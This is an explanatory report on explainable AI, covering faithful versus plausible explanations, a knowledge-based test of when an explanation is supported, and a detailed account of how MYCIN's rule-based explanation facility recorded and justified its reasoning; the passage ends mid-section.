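# What a machine must know about its own reasoning to explain it

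## What makes a machine's explanation of its own answer valid?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how a program can give reasons for its answers, such as diagnoses or loan decisions. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, when the builders of medical advice programs expected doctors to accept a recommendation more readily if the program could explain it. An explanation can read well and still be false, and the person who receives it usually cannot check it. Its validity depends on whether it accurately describes the program's reasoning and whether the program had the information needed to produce it.

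It helps to divide the program into a reasoner, which produces the answer, and an *explanation system*, which produces the statement of why. Scott, Clancey and colleagues drew this line in *Methods for Generating Explanations* when they described the medical program MYCIN, which already had all the parts it needed to reach conclusions before the "explanation capability" was added. The explanation system's *knowledge state* is everything it has access to about the reasoner. That may include rules, a log of steps or the numbers inside a network, or it may be only inputs and outputs, even when the reasoner is excellent at its job.

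### Four kinds of reasoner

One small example will do for most of what follows. A lender approves a loan if the applicant's income is high (*a*) and the applicant has no past default (*b*). Each feature counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The lender has records of 100 past applicants:

| Income high (*a*) | No past default (*b*) | *a* + *b* | Past applicants | Answer under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
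| 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse |

A rule-based system stores its expertise as if-then rules, usually written by people. Scott and colleagues describe three components: the rules, a database of facts about the case, and an interpreter. The interpreter is a program that picks a rule, compares its conditions with the database and, if they hold, adds the rule's conclusion to the database. That conclusion can satisfy the conditions of further rules, so an answer may rest on a long chain of them. The lender needs only one rule, "if income is high and there is no past default, approve", and refuses everyone else.

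A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each internal node tests a feature of the case, and each branch leads to another node or to a leaf, which holds the answer. A learning program usually builds the tree from past cases, working from the top down. The lender's policy fits two different trees. The income-first tree tests income first, refuses everyone whose income is not high, and tests the rest for a past default. The default-first tree runs the same two tests in the opposite order. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) use a pair like this to illustrate that a tree fixes an order of evaluation as well as a decision, and that both orders are equally justified. Many practical systems are ensembles, which combine the answers of many trees by a vote or an average. Each tree in an ensemble remains readable, but no single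 path leads to the ensemble's answer.

A neural network is made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training sets the weights through small corrections over many examples, and after training they stay the same from case to case. The values the units produce on a particular case are the *activations*. A single unit is enough for the lender. It has a weight of 1 on each feature and fires when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5, which happens only in the top row of the table. Large networks have billions of weights that nobody chose individually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

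A language model is a neural network that processes text. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer has some components that carry information between positions in the text and others that transform it at each position. A loan officer could give such a model the policy and an applicant's details, ask for a decision, and then ask for the reason. The same network would produce both the answer and the explanation by predicting tokens, which makes it awkward to separate the reasoner from the explanation system. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation is correct.

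### What an explanation can be about

A lender might send an applicant any of three sentences that look alike but make different claims. "The program tested your income first" is a *process explanation*, which describes steps that produced the answer. "With a past default you would have been refused" is an *input-output explanation*, which describes how the answer depends on the inputs, whatever happens in between. "People who have defaulted before are more likely to default again" is a *justification*, a claim about the world that gives a reason why the policy is right.

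Each of these can be true while another is false. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a past default. The income-first tree tests income, finds it low and refuses the loan. "The program refused you on your income and never reached your default record" is a true process explanation. The applicant may well conclude that a higher income would have secured the loan, but that input-output claim is false, because the program would have refused the application at the next node for the default. Conversely, someone whom the default-first tree approved might be told that the program tested income first and that a change in either feature would have lost them the loan. That explanation is wrong about the steps but right about how the decision depends on the features.

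A decision can be unjustified even when the prediction behind it is accurate and the computation is fully open to inspection. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, no one has measured diligence, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. A justification can also be sound without being the reason the program used. If a lender's program decides by postcode, it may be true that past defaulters repay less often, but that doesn't describe how the program decides.

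The process behind an answer matters partly because two models that give the same answers now may give different ones when conditions change. Suppose an applicant with a past default leaves the income field blank. The default-first tree refuses at once, while the income-first tree gets stuck at its first node. McTavish and colleagues point out this difference in their own pair of trees. The stakes are higher with large networks. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts, and a user may not learn which one relies on shortcuts until it fails.

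### Faithful, plausible, and true by luck

An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of the reasoning it describes, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two. In its clearest case, a text generator learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce convincing text, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches what the model did. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because the reader can mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. The paper gives the example of a judge who makes this mistake when shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

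A useful explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at judging when to trust the model, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with its reasoning. Human raters can't identify faithful explanations just by reading them either, because they would already need to understand the model.

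So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, using tests that rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found one such assumption in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state it to open it to debate and leave its merits to later work. The lender's two trees are a counterexample. Under the assumption, an explanation system that describes the income-first and default-first trees differently counts as unfaithful, even though it describes each correctly. A test built on this assumption therefore measures the truth of input-output explanations, not faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

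Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that explanations of complex models can be strictly faithful. Because an explanation simplifies, it will deviate from the model somewhere. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs.

Even a faithful explanation may be true only by luck. Suppose that when the lender installed the income-first tree, someone set the website to show the line "We looked at your income first" under every decision. The line is true, but it would still appear after an engineer swapped in the default-first tree, when it would be false. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, ruled out canned text because nobody can ensure that it still matches a program as the program changes. They required the explanation facility to build its text from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve the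 problem, and called this property fidelity.

People may be in a similar position. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher-order thought processes. People do sometimes report the causes of their behaviour correctly, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that they do so by applying a general theory about what causes what, which happens to fit.

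*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's description of its internal state to be accurate and grounded, meaning that the description would change if the state were different. If a model describes itself as a transformer because it learned to from its training data, the description is accurate but not grounded. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) set the same two conditions in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, but use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy alone. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection between the state and the report.

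### A test of support

Whether an explanation system has grounds for a statement about a reasoner depends on what else could be true given what the system can observe. In this report's working definition, which is not standard in the field, a knowledge state *supports* a statement if the statement is true of every reasoner that would look the same from that state. Let the knowledge state K(*s*) be everything the system can observe about a reasoner *s*. Then K(*s*) supports a statement φ exactly when φ is true of every reasoner *s′* for which K(*s′*) = K(*s*).

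Suppose the explanation system has only *black-box access* to the lender's program, meaning it can submit inputs and see outputs. It submits all four combinations of features, and the program approves one. The single rule, the two trees and the threshold unit would all have produced these results. The knowledge state supports "Approval takes both features" because the statement holds for all of them. It does not support "The program tests income first", which is false for the default-first tree, even if the program happens to be the income-first tree. If the program is the income-first tree and the system can also see its structure, the system can rule out the default-first tree, and the statement about order gains support. More access can only remove look-alikes, so it never takes support away. A supported statement is always true because it holds for every reasoner that looks the same to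 the system, including the actual one.

The definition adapts one from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, knowing something means that it is true in every world one considers possible given one's current information. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* illustrates this with a game in which two players each receive one of three cards, A, B and C, and the third lies face down. A player who holds A considers two deals possible, one in which the opponent has B and one in which the opponent has C. The player therefore knows that the opponent has B or C, but not which.

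Mukundan and colleagues put the limit in terms of probability. Let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for a hidden mechanism. For any rule *q* that relates the hidden part to the observed part, the joint distribution

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) · *q*(*z* | *o*)

yields exactly the same observations, *p*(*o*). Someone who knew *p*(*o*) perfectly would still have no way to choose among the different *q*'s, and more data of the same kind would not help. What would help is a different kind of evidence, or a defensible reason to exclude some of the candidates. For the lender's program, a million further test applications would leave the order of the tests as obscure as before, and one look at the tree would settle it.

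Complete access to a machine's workings settles statements about its weights and sums, but it can leave higher-level statements unsettled. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With full access to the network, they searched it exhaustively and found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each sub-network could be consistently interpreted as a circuit of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gave 45,543 accounts in total, most of which contradict one another. The criteria for calling a unit "an OR gate" were too loose to pick out one account, so a sentence such as "the network first takes the OR of its inputs" can't be called true or false until someone tightens them. Méloux and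 colleagues allow that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

Support determines which statements an explanation system is in a position to make, but not why it made a given one. A website with full access to the income-first tree could still print its typed-in line. The knowledge state would support the line, but the line would still be canned text and would not meet Moore and Paris's causal requirement.

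### Is the test too strict?

Ordinary inference is uncertain, so a test that demands truth in every possible case may reject almost every conclusion. For example, a program that follows the lender's policy except on Tuesdays would look the same on a Monday as one that always follows it. Under the strict test, black-box trials run on a Monday support no statement about what the program will do on Tuesday.

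Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, faced the same problem about human knowledge. Lewis held that knowing something requires evidence that eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that one may properly ignore. Without that exception, far-fetched possibilities, such as hallucinogens in the tap water, would leave us knowing almost nothing. An explanation system can make the same exception if someone writes down which possibilities it ignores, such as a fake log, faulty hardware or a program that changes between trials. Lewis adds that nobody may properly ignore the possibility that is actually the case, and this rule applies well to machines too. If the program does change between trials, assuming that it doesn't gives the explanation no support.

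Under a weaker version of the test, which does not require certainty, a knowledge state weakly supports a statement if the statement is true of most of the reasoners that are likely given the evidence. This is closer to how people reason, and for a large network it may be the only version anyone can apply. Suppose nine lenders in ten build their trees income-first. An explanation system with black-box access could then report that the program probably tested income first. That estimate is reasonable, but it is based on what most lenders do, not on evidence about this program, so customers of the tenth lender would receive the same report. In Lewis's lottery example, a ticket holder who is almost certain of losing, and is right, still does not know it, however many tickets there are. Similarly, Mukundan and colleagues note that in statistical models a prior assumption can select one explanation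 without the observations having identified it. A weakly supported statement should therefore include the word "probably" and state the assumption that the probability rests on.

### What the lender's program could truthfully report

All four forms of the program approve an applicant with a high income and no past default. Black-box access to any one of them is enough to justify telling the applicant, "The program approved you. With a low income, or with a past default, it would have refused you." That may be all the applicant needs to know about what to maintain before the next loan, since the advice is the same whichever form the lender uses.

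An explanation system with access to the single rule and the facts of the case can add that one rule produced the approval and that both of its conditions held. It cannot yet report which condition the program checked first, because that depends on the interpreter. Scott and colleagues therefore counted an understanding of the interpreter among the things an explanation capability needs.

A truthful report on the income-first tree can say that it tested income, then the default record, and then approved the loan. For the default-first tree, the order of the tests is reversed. The last test doesn't deserve the credit for the approval just because it came last. By that rule, the credit would go to the clean record in the first tree and to income in the second, even though both trees compute the same function. How to divide the credit between the features numerically is a separate problem.

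The threshold unit fired because its two features summed to 2, which is above its threshold of 1.5. It did not check the features in any order, so "The program checked your income and then your record" would be a false explanation. The weights also support the input-output explanation, that both features were needed, without testing the unit on other inputs, because one feature alone contributes only 1. If the threshold had been 0.5, either feature would have been enough.

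Neither the four forms nor the 100 records give a reason why high earners without defaults make good borrowers. The records show features but not whether anyone repaid. Repayment histories would help only partly, because they would exist only for people who received loans. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where employers see performance mainly for the people they hired.

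## What must a rule-based system record to say how and why it reached a conclusion?

The lender's program has a single rule, so printing that rule explains most of what the program does. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. A doctor answered questions about a patient and the patient's laboratory cultures, and MYCIN worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and which drugs to give. It reached its conclusions through chains of rules, so to explain a conclusion it needed a record of which rules the interpreter had used and why it had used them.

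MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe gave the program a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team saw that the same rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why MYCIN was asking a question, so they devised a way to translate it. But RULE showed only one rule in the chain of reasoning. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which a doctor could repeat to move up from the current question towards the program's main goal, and added HOW, which went down into other branches of the reasoning.

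### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN stored most facts as an object, a property and a value, such as "ORGANISM-1, shape, rod". Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes two procedures that find the values. FINDOUT takes a property, looks up the list of rules that can conclude something about it, and passes each rule to MONITOR. MONITOR checks the rule's conditions one at a time. If a condition mentions a property that has no value yet, MONITOR calls FINDOUT again, and this call opens a new goal below the old one. When the rules cannot supply a value, FINDOUT asks the doctor. For laboratory results, it asks the doctor first and tries the rules only if the doctor doesn't know.

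This method is called backward chaining because the interpreter starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts needed to establish it. For example, to determine whether an organism needs treatment, MYCIN must first determine whether the organism is significant. One rule for that depends on whether the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where a culture came from, so the program prompts the user for the answer. Almost every question therefore comes from a rule that MYCIN is trying to apply to reach a particular goal.

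### What the explanation system needs

*Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) lists what an explanation system needs to answer questions about a rule-based consultation program. It needs a record of all the deductions in the consultation and access to the knowledge base, which holds the rules, general medical facts and the facts of the current case. It also needs to understand individual rules and how the interpreter works, including when the interpreter will try a rule and how a rule can fail. Some elementary logic, set theory and arithmetic would let it answer questions that require an inference. MYCIN had no general store of such logic, so a doctor who wanted to know whether two organisms were the same had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

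Scott and colleagues divided the work between two components. The reasoning status checker answers questions during the consultation, mainly through WHY and HOW. The general question answerer handles a wider range of questions, typed in English, during or after the consultation.

Both kinds of explanation require the system to interpret its own rules. The developers wrote every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, and each primitive has a template that labels its parts. Under Rule 009, for example, a gram-negative, spherical organism is probably *Neisseria*. (Gram staining sorts bacteria into positive and negative by how they take up a dye.) In LISP, the rule's conclusion is written `CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800`. The template for `CONCLUDE` labels the five arguments as the object, the property, the value, the certainty of the conditions and the strength of the rule.

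The program finds the rules that could identify an organism as *Neisseria* by taking the rules that draw conclusions about identity and keeping those with NEISSERIA in the value slot. Nobody has to write a description of a new rule if it uses the same primitives. Davis (1980), in *Explanation*, points out that the explanation routines examine the same code that the reasoner is about to execute. That comes close to the fidelity that Moore and Paris later required.

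The rules don't show what happened in a particular case. For that, MYCIN builds a *history tree* as it runs. Each node is a goal, with a note of whether the interpreter asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule opens a new goal, the node for that goal hangs below the node that contains the rule. Scott and colleagues give part of a tree:

- **Identity of ORGANISM-1:** question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
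  - **Gram stain:** question 11
  - **Category:** Rule 037 succeeded
    - **Hospital-acquired:** question 15

The interpreter writes these entries as it works, whereas a language model's written reasoning is generated text that may not match the computation behind it.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a step. Davis counted each use of a rule as one step, assuming that a replay of the program's actions can explain them if the level of detail is right. A chess program that reports only that it "picked the best choice" omits the useful detail, while a report on each movement of data inside the processor would make that detail hard to find. Rules suited MYCIN because doctors had supplied them at about the level of detail that other doctors could follow. Davis doubted that the approach would work for numerical programs. Replaying the arithmetic that sets the parameters of an electrical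 network would be accurate but would explain little of the reasoning.

The team wrote a separate piece of code, called a specialist, for each type of question. A specialist searches the history tree, the rules or both, then picks a suitable answer form and fills in the blanks. The published examples show how this works, but they come from more than one run of the program, so they aren't always consistent about what a given rule did.

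### Why did MYCIN ask that?

In question 15 of one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient's infection with ORGANISM-1 was hospital-acquired. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions were already true: the organism was gram-negative, a rod, and facultative, meaning it could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

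When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN explained the next goal up. It needed the category to identify the organism using Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category. Neither answer gives a medical reason for believing the rules, and MYCIN had no way to supply one.

Both answers use the record of open goals to find the rule that prompted the question. The templates let the program read that rule's conditions and separate those already true from those it has yet to check. The specialist also relies on the fact that the interpreter asks a question because an open rule needs the answer.

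Davis gives another example in which MYCIN asked the same question with the same three facts, but this time because of Rule 050, which treats a hospital-acquired infection as weak evidence (.2) for *Pseudomonas*. An explanation system that had Rules 037 and 050 but no record of the open goal could not determine which rule had prompted the question. Under the support test, its knowledge state would support "some rule uses this answer" but not "Rule 037 needs it now".

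The same problem is worse in a system that keeps only its final state. At the end of a consultation, the database may contain the organism's category, but no open goal or half-checked rule remains. Scott and colleagues conclude that if users cannot interrupt a program, it can answer questions only about its final state and will have no reasoning status checker. Shortliffe describes how MYCIN kept a list of its questions, with the property each one concerned and the rule that had led to it, so that it could explain an earlier question afterwards.

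WHY is also ambiguous. A doctor might mean "Why ask that now?" or "Why ask that instead of something else?", and MYCIN could answer neither. It therefore began its answer by printing how it had interpreted the question, so the doctor could see which question it was answering.

### How did it establish a fact?

The doctor next asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN answered that Rule 027 had given strong evidence (.8) that it was facultative and weak evidence (.2) that it was anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen. The specialist found the rule and both its conclusions in the history tree.

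The numbers are *certainty factors*, which MYCIN's developers used instead of probabilities. They run from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. MYCIN treated a value as known only if its certainty was above .2, a threshold the developers chose by experience, so the evidence for anaerobic fell just short.

Certainty also passes along the chain of rules. MYCIN takes the certainty of a rule's weakest condition and multiplies it by the strength of the rule. Suppose the doctor gave the other facts in Rule 037 without any qualification. The weakest condition is then that the organism is facultative, at .8, and the rule contributes

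.8 × .8 = .64

towards the category. The .8 that MYCIN printed in answer to WHY was the strength of the rule itself. It was a true statement about Rule 037, but a doctor who took it for the program's confidence in this patient's case would be misled. To give the second figure, an explanation system needs the certainty of each condition as well as the text of the rule.

When two rules support the same value with positive certainties X and Y, MYCIN combines them as

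Z = X + Y(1 − X).

Each additional supporting rule closes part of the gap between the running total and 1. In one example, a doctor asked how MYCIN knew that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, and the program listed three rules with the running total after each: .47 after Rule 021, .55 after Rule 084 and .74 after Rule 003. Rule 003's own contribution, Y, can be calculated from the last two totals. Solving .55 + .45Y = .74 gives a Y of about .42.

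A program that stored only the final .74 could report how certain it was but not why. Many combinations of rules could produce that total, and the formula gives the same result whichever rule is applied first, so the total doesn't show which rules were used or in what order.

The simplest answer in the consultation also depends on a separate record. When the doctor asked how MYCIN knew that the gram stain was negative, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. Shortliffe explains that the database stores a value in the same form whether the doctor supplied it or a rule inferred it. MYCIN records the value's source separately. Without that record, the program could not have distinguished its own inference from the doctor's answer.

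Translating a rule into English can hide a change in its meaning. MYCIN translated one of its tests as "not known with certainty". In Shortliffe's definition, the test succeeded whenever the best-supported value had a certainty below 1. In the version Davis describes, the certainty also had to be at least .2. If an organism's most likely category had a certainty of .1, the test would succeed under Shortliffe's definition and fail in the version Davis describes, but the doctor would read the same phrase. Davis found that such stock phrases were often unclear, so his explanation program, TEIRESIAS, printed the numerical range at the end of the explanation.

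### Why did it not reach some other conclusion?

A system needs more than a log of events to explain why it did not reach a conclusion. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program replied that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus and that this rule had not succeeded. The doctor asked for details, and MYCIN replied that the interpreter had never tried the rule because its second condition, that the organism is a coccus (a sphere), was already false. When questioned further, MYCIN explained that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

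A log of successful rules would not include Rule 033. To explain a missing conclusion, the specialist has to start from the rules and find every one that could have led to it. It then uses the history tree and knowledge of how rules fail to find out what blocked each one. It also has to infer that a conclusion is missing if something blocked every route to it, and that an organism with one definite shape has no other shape.

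Such an answer is a claim about all the relevant rules, so it is false if the list omits a rule that succeeded. Adding a rule to MYCIN therefore meant adding the rule's name to the list for each property it could draw a conclusion about.

Even a complete list may not justify saying that streptococcus was "ruled out", which suggests a certainty factor of −1. The failure of Rule 033 shows only that this rule produced no evidence for streptococcus. When a doctor asked directly whether ORGANISM-1 was a streptococcus, MYCIN printed "No" and a list of eight other organisms with their certainties. The explanation supports a more cautious answer, that no rule had given a reason to think it was.

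Another doctor asked why MYCIN had not used Rule 112 to find out about ORGANISM-1. The program answered that doing so would have caused circular reasoning, and offered to show the circle:

1. To find the organism's identity, the interpreter tried Rule 021, which needed an earlier organism that might have the same identity.
2. To find such an organism, it tried Rule 005, which needed to know whether ORGANISM-1 grows with oxygen.
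3. To find that out, it tried Rule 031, which needed the organism's category.
4. To find the category, it could have used Rule 112, but that rule needed the organism's identity.

According to Shortliffe, the interpreter avoids such loops by keeping track of every property it is currently trying to find and skipping any rule with one of those properties among its conditions. It skipped Rule 112 for this reason, not because the rule had failed, and the rule's conditions may well have been true. If MYCIN had needed the category when it was not already trying to find the identity, the interpreter could have used the rule.

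To give this answer, the specialist needs the chain of goals that were open at that moment and the interpreter's policy on loops. From the rules and facts alone, it could determine that Rule 112 had produced no conclusion, but it might then search for a false condition as the cause.

These are only some of the reasons why a rule may play no part in a consultation. The examples that Scott and colleagues give include at least five:

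| Rule | Why it contributed nothing | What the explanation system must have |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | The interpreter tried it and its first condition failed | The reason for the failure |
| 033 | One of its conditions was already false | The rule's conditions and the facts at that time |
| 178 | MYCIN was already certain of what the rule could establish | The certainty at that time, and the policy of stopping at certainty |
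| 109 | Nothing had made its conclusion a goal | A complete record of goals |
| 112 | It needed a property that the interpreter was already trying to find | The open goals, and the policy on loops |

A record that marked rules only as "used" or "not used" would fail to distinguish the five, and the difference matters to anyone correcting the program. A failed condition might point to a wrong fact about the patient, while a rule that no goal called for may point to a missing connection between rules.

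### General questions and Davis's rule models

A doctor could ask about MYCIN's practice in general, for example, "How do you decide that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*?" MYCIN answered this question with a summary followed by a list of five rules. It took the summary from a *rule model*, an abstract description of a group of rules, which the program generated by reading the rules and noting what most of them had in common. Davis had designed rule models mainly to help experts add new knowledge to the program.

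In this case, the summary was that the rules generally use one or more of where the culture came from, the organism's gram stain and its shape, and that gram stain and shape tend to appear together. This answer describes the rules rather than a consultation, so it doesn't use the history tree.

The summary would make a poor explanation of a single diagnosis. One of the five rules, Rule 184, requires a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category is unknown. If Rule 184 had produced the diagnosis, the summary would include where the culture came from, which the rule does not test, and leave out that the organism is facultative, which the rule does test. Only the record of the case can show which of the five rules MYCIN used.

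### What happens when the program changes?

Rules change as a program develops. In Shortliffe's account, Rule 037 applies to an aerobic organism of uncertain identity and has no condition about hospitals. In the consultation described above, Rule 037 applies to a facultative organism and has a condition about where the patient caught the infection. MYCIN's explanations can reflect such an edit because the program reads the current rule. But if a saved record contains only "Rule 037 succeeded", someone who opens it after the edit may attribute the new conditions to the old case. The record needs either the text of the rule or a version number.

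The interpreter poses a harder problem, because MYCIN never read the interpreter's code. Scott and colleagues considered three ways to give an explanation system knowledge of the interpreter. The system could read the code, it could consult a stored description of it, or the programmers could build what they knew into each specialist. They chose the third. Doing this for hundreds of rules would have been impractical, but there was only one interpreter, and each specialist needed to know only a small part of how it worked. That knowledge then existed only in how the specialist's code was organised.

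Some parts of MYCIN did not fit the model on which the specialists were based. The program asked where a specimen came from as soon as it created an entry for a new culture, before any rule needed the answer, because Shortliffe had found that doctors were annoyed if the basic questions did not come first. A specialist would have found no rule behind this question, so Davis added a special response. It stated that the site was one of two standard things to determine about a culture and gave examples of how it might be useful later. The explanation was accurate because a programmer had noticed the exception and written code for it.

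Much of the process of choosing drugs ran in complex LISP code outside the rules, so TEIRESIAS could not explain it. Leaving the user without an answer is at least safer than giving a false one.

Changing the interpreter without changing the specialists can produce false answers. In one of Davis's examples, a doctor asks how MYCIN is deciding which organisms the treatment should cover. TEIRESIAS answers that MYCIN has used Rule 162, is using Rule 095 and will try Rule 115 later. MYCIN hasn't tried Rule 115 yet, so that part of the answer can't come from the history tree. TEIRESIAS produces it with separate code that simulates what the interpreter will do.

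Suppose a developer then makes the interpreter faster by having it skip every rule weaker than .3. Rule 115 has a strength of .2, so the interpreter will never try it. TEIRESIAS will still print that Rule 115 comes later, and no error will appear, because nothing compares the simulation with the real interpreter. If the doctor later asks why MYCIN did not use Rule 115, the specialist can choose only from the old reasons. It might report that no goal had called for the rule, which would also be false.

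Answers about past successes are safer than answers about what the program will do or why it did not do something. The interpreter itself makes the entry when Rule 027 succeeds, and the new policy on weak rules does not change that entry. The other answers depend on a model of the interpreter as well as the record. By Lewis's rule, they lose their support once that model no longer matches the interpreter.

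Davis acknowledged that almost any change to MYCIN's control structure required a matching change to the explanation routines. Accuracy was his first design goal, partly because he wanted the explanations to be useful for debugging. Developers who used them that way had some chance of noticing a mismatch, but a doctor who had never seen the code had very little chance.

Davis proposed giving TEIRESIAS a representation of the control structure that it could examine. He thought the source code was unsuitable because it contains too much detail about implementation and too little about intention. LISP's CAR operation, for instance, returns the first element of a list, but inside a loop the programmer may mean "the next element". A separate description could state such intentions, but it could go out of date unless the interpreter also ran from it. MYCIN already handled its medical rules this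 way, and Davis took small steps towards doing the same for control by writing parts of it as rules about rules.

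## Why could rule-based systems not justify their own rules?

MYCIN could show a doctor the rule behind a conclusion, but it could not justify the rule. William Clancey, who had worked on its explanation system, encountered this limit while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he describes the team's surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations helped students.

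In one consultation about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a *compromised host*, someone with weakened defences against infection. The user could type WHY three times to follow the program's goals from that question to Rule 543, under which a meningitis patient who takes corticosteroids may have an *E. coli* infection. A student could read the whole chain and still not understand how corticosteroids are connected to *E. coli*.

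### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

One of MYCIN's simplest rules forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under 8 years old. Clancey sets out the reasoning behind it as a causal chain:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
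5. Therefore, the doctor should not give the drug.

MYCIN stored only the two ends of this chain. These were enough for it to prescribe, because the steps in between are much the same for every child and testing them would add nothing.

Two experts could have written MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children for different reasons, one to protect children's teeth and the other in the mistaken belief that the drug doesn't work in children. They would have typed the same line and produced identical programs. Access to the rules is therefore enough to establish that MYCIN rejected tetracycline because the patient was six, but not what the rule is for.

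The missing reason can change what a doctor should do. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children protects their teeth can decide to break it when an infection might kill the patient. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception or for warning a doctor that one might exist.

Clancey doubts that the experts had worked through the whole chain and then left most of it out when they wrote the rule. Doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they were so slow and tentative that they clearly had not consciously gone through those steps before. Asking the expert afterwards may therefore produce a justification, but not necessarily the reason the expert adopted the rule.

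A rule can be useful without a correct justification. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and they remembered this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited that explanation, but the sign is still good evidence and the story still helps people remember it.

A causal chain also has no natural end. Someone could ask which molecules take part in chelation, and the answers would soon lead into the theory of chemical bonds. Most readers are satisfied earlier, when they hear that the drug discolours teeth. According to Clancey, this is because it connects the rule to a pattern they already know, that doctors avoid drugs with undesirable effects on the body. How much detail a justification needs therefore depends on the reader as well as the rule.

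### Four kinds of justification

Not every rule hides a causal chain. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules rest on four kinds of justification:

| Kind of rule | Example | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (.6) | The properties of a class of organisms |
| Causal | No tetracycline under age 8 | A process linking the condition to the conclusion |
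| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
| Domain fact | If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient did not receive it adequately | The medical definition of "adequately" |

MYCIN stored definitions, class properties, facts about the world and causal rules in the same if-then form, without labels. Labels would have helped, because saying that a rule is a definition, a class property or a fact about the world explains it reasonably well. Causal rules need more explanation, which sometimes nobody could supply. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described medical complications, which were hard to express in terms of anatomy and physiology.

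The certainty factors also had a meaning that MYCIN did not record. In a causal rule, the number generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about costs and benefits, namely how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. MYCIN could report exactly how it had combined its .4s and .2s, but not how much of a .4 came from the evidence and how much from that judgement.

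### The steroids rule

Rule 543, the steroids rule, has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that the organism may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1). Clancey uses it to distinguish three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN lacked.

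*Support* knowledge justifies the link between steroids and these organisms. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

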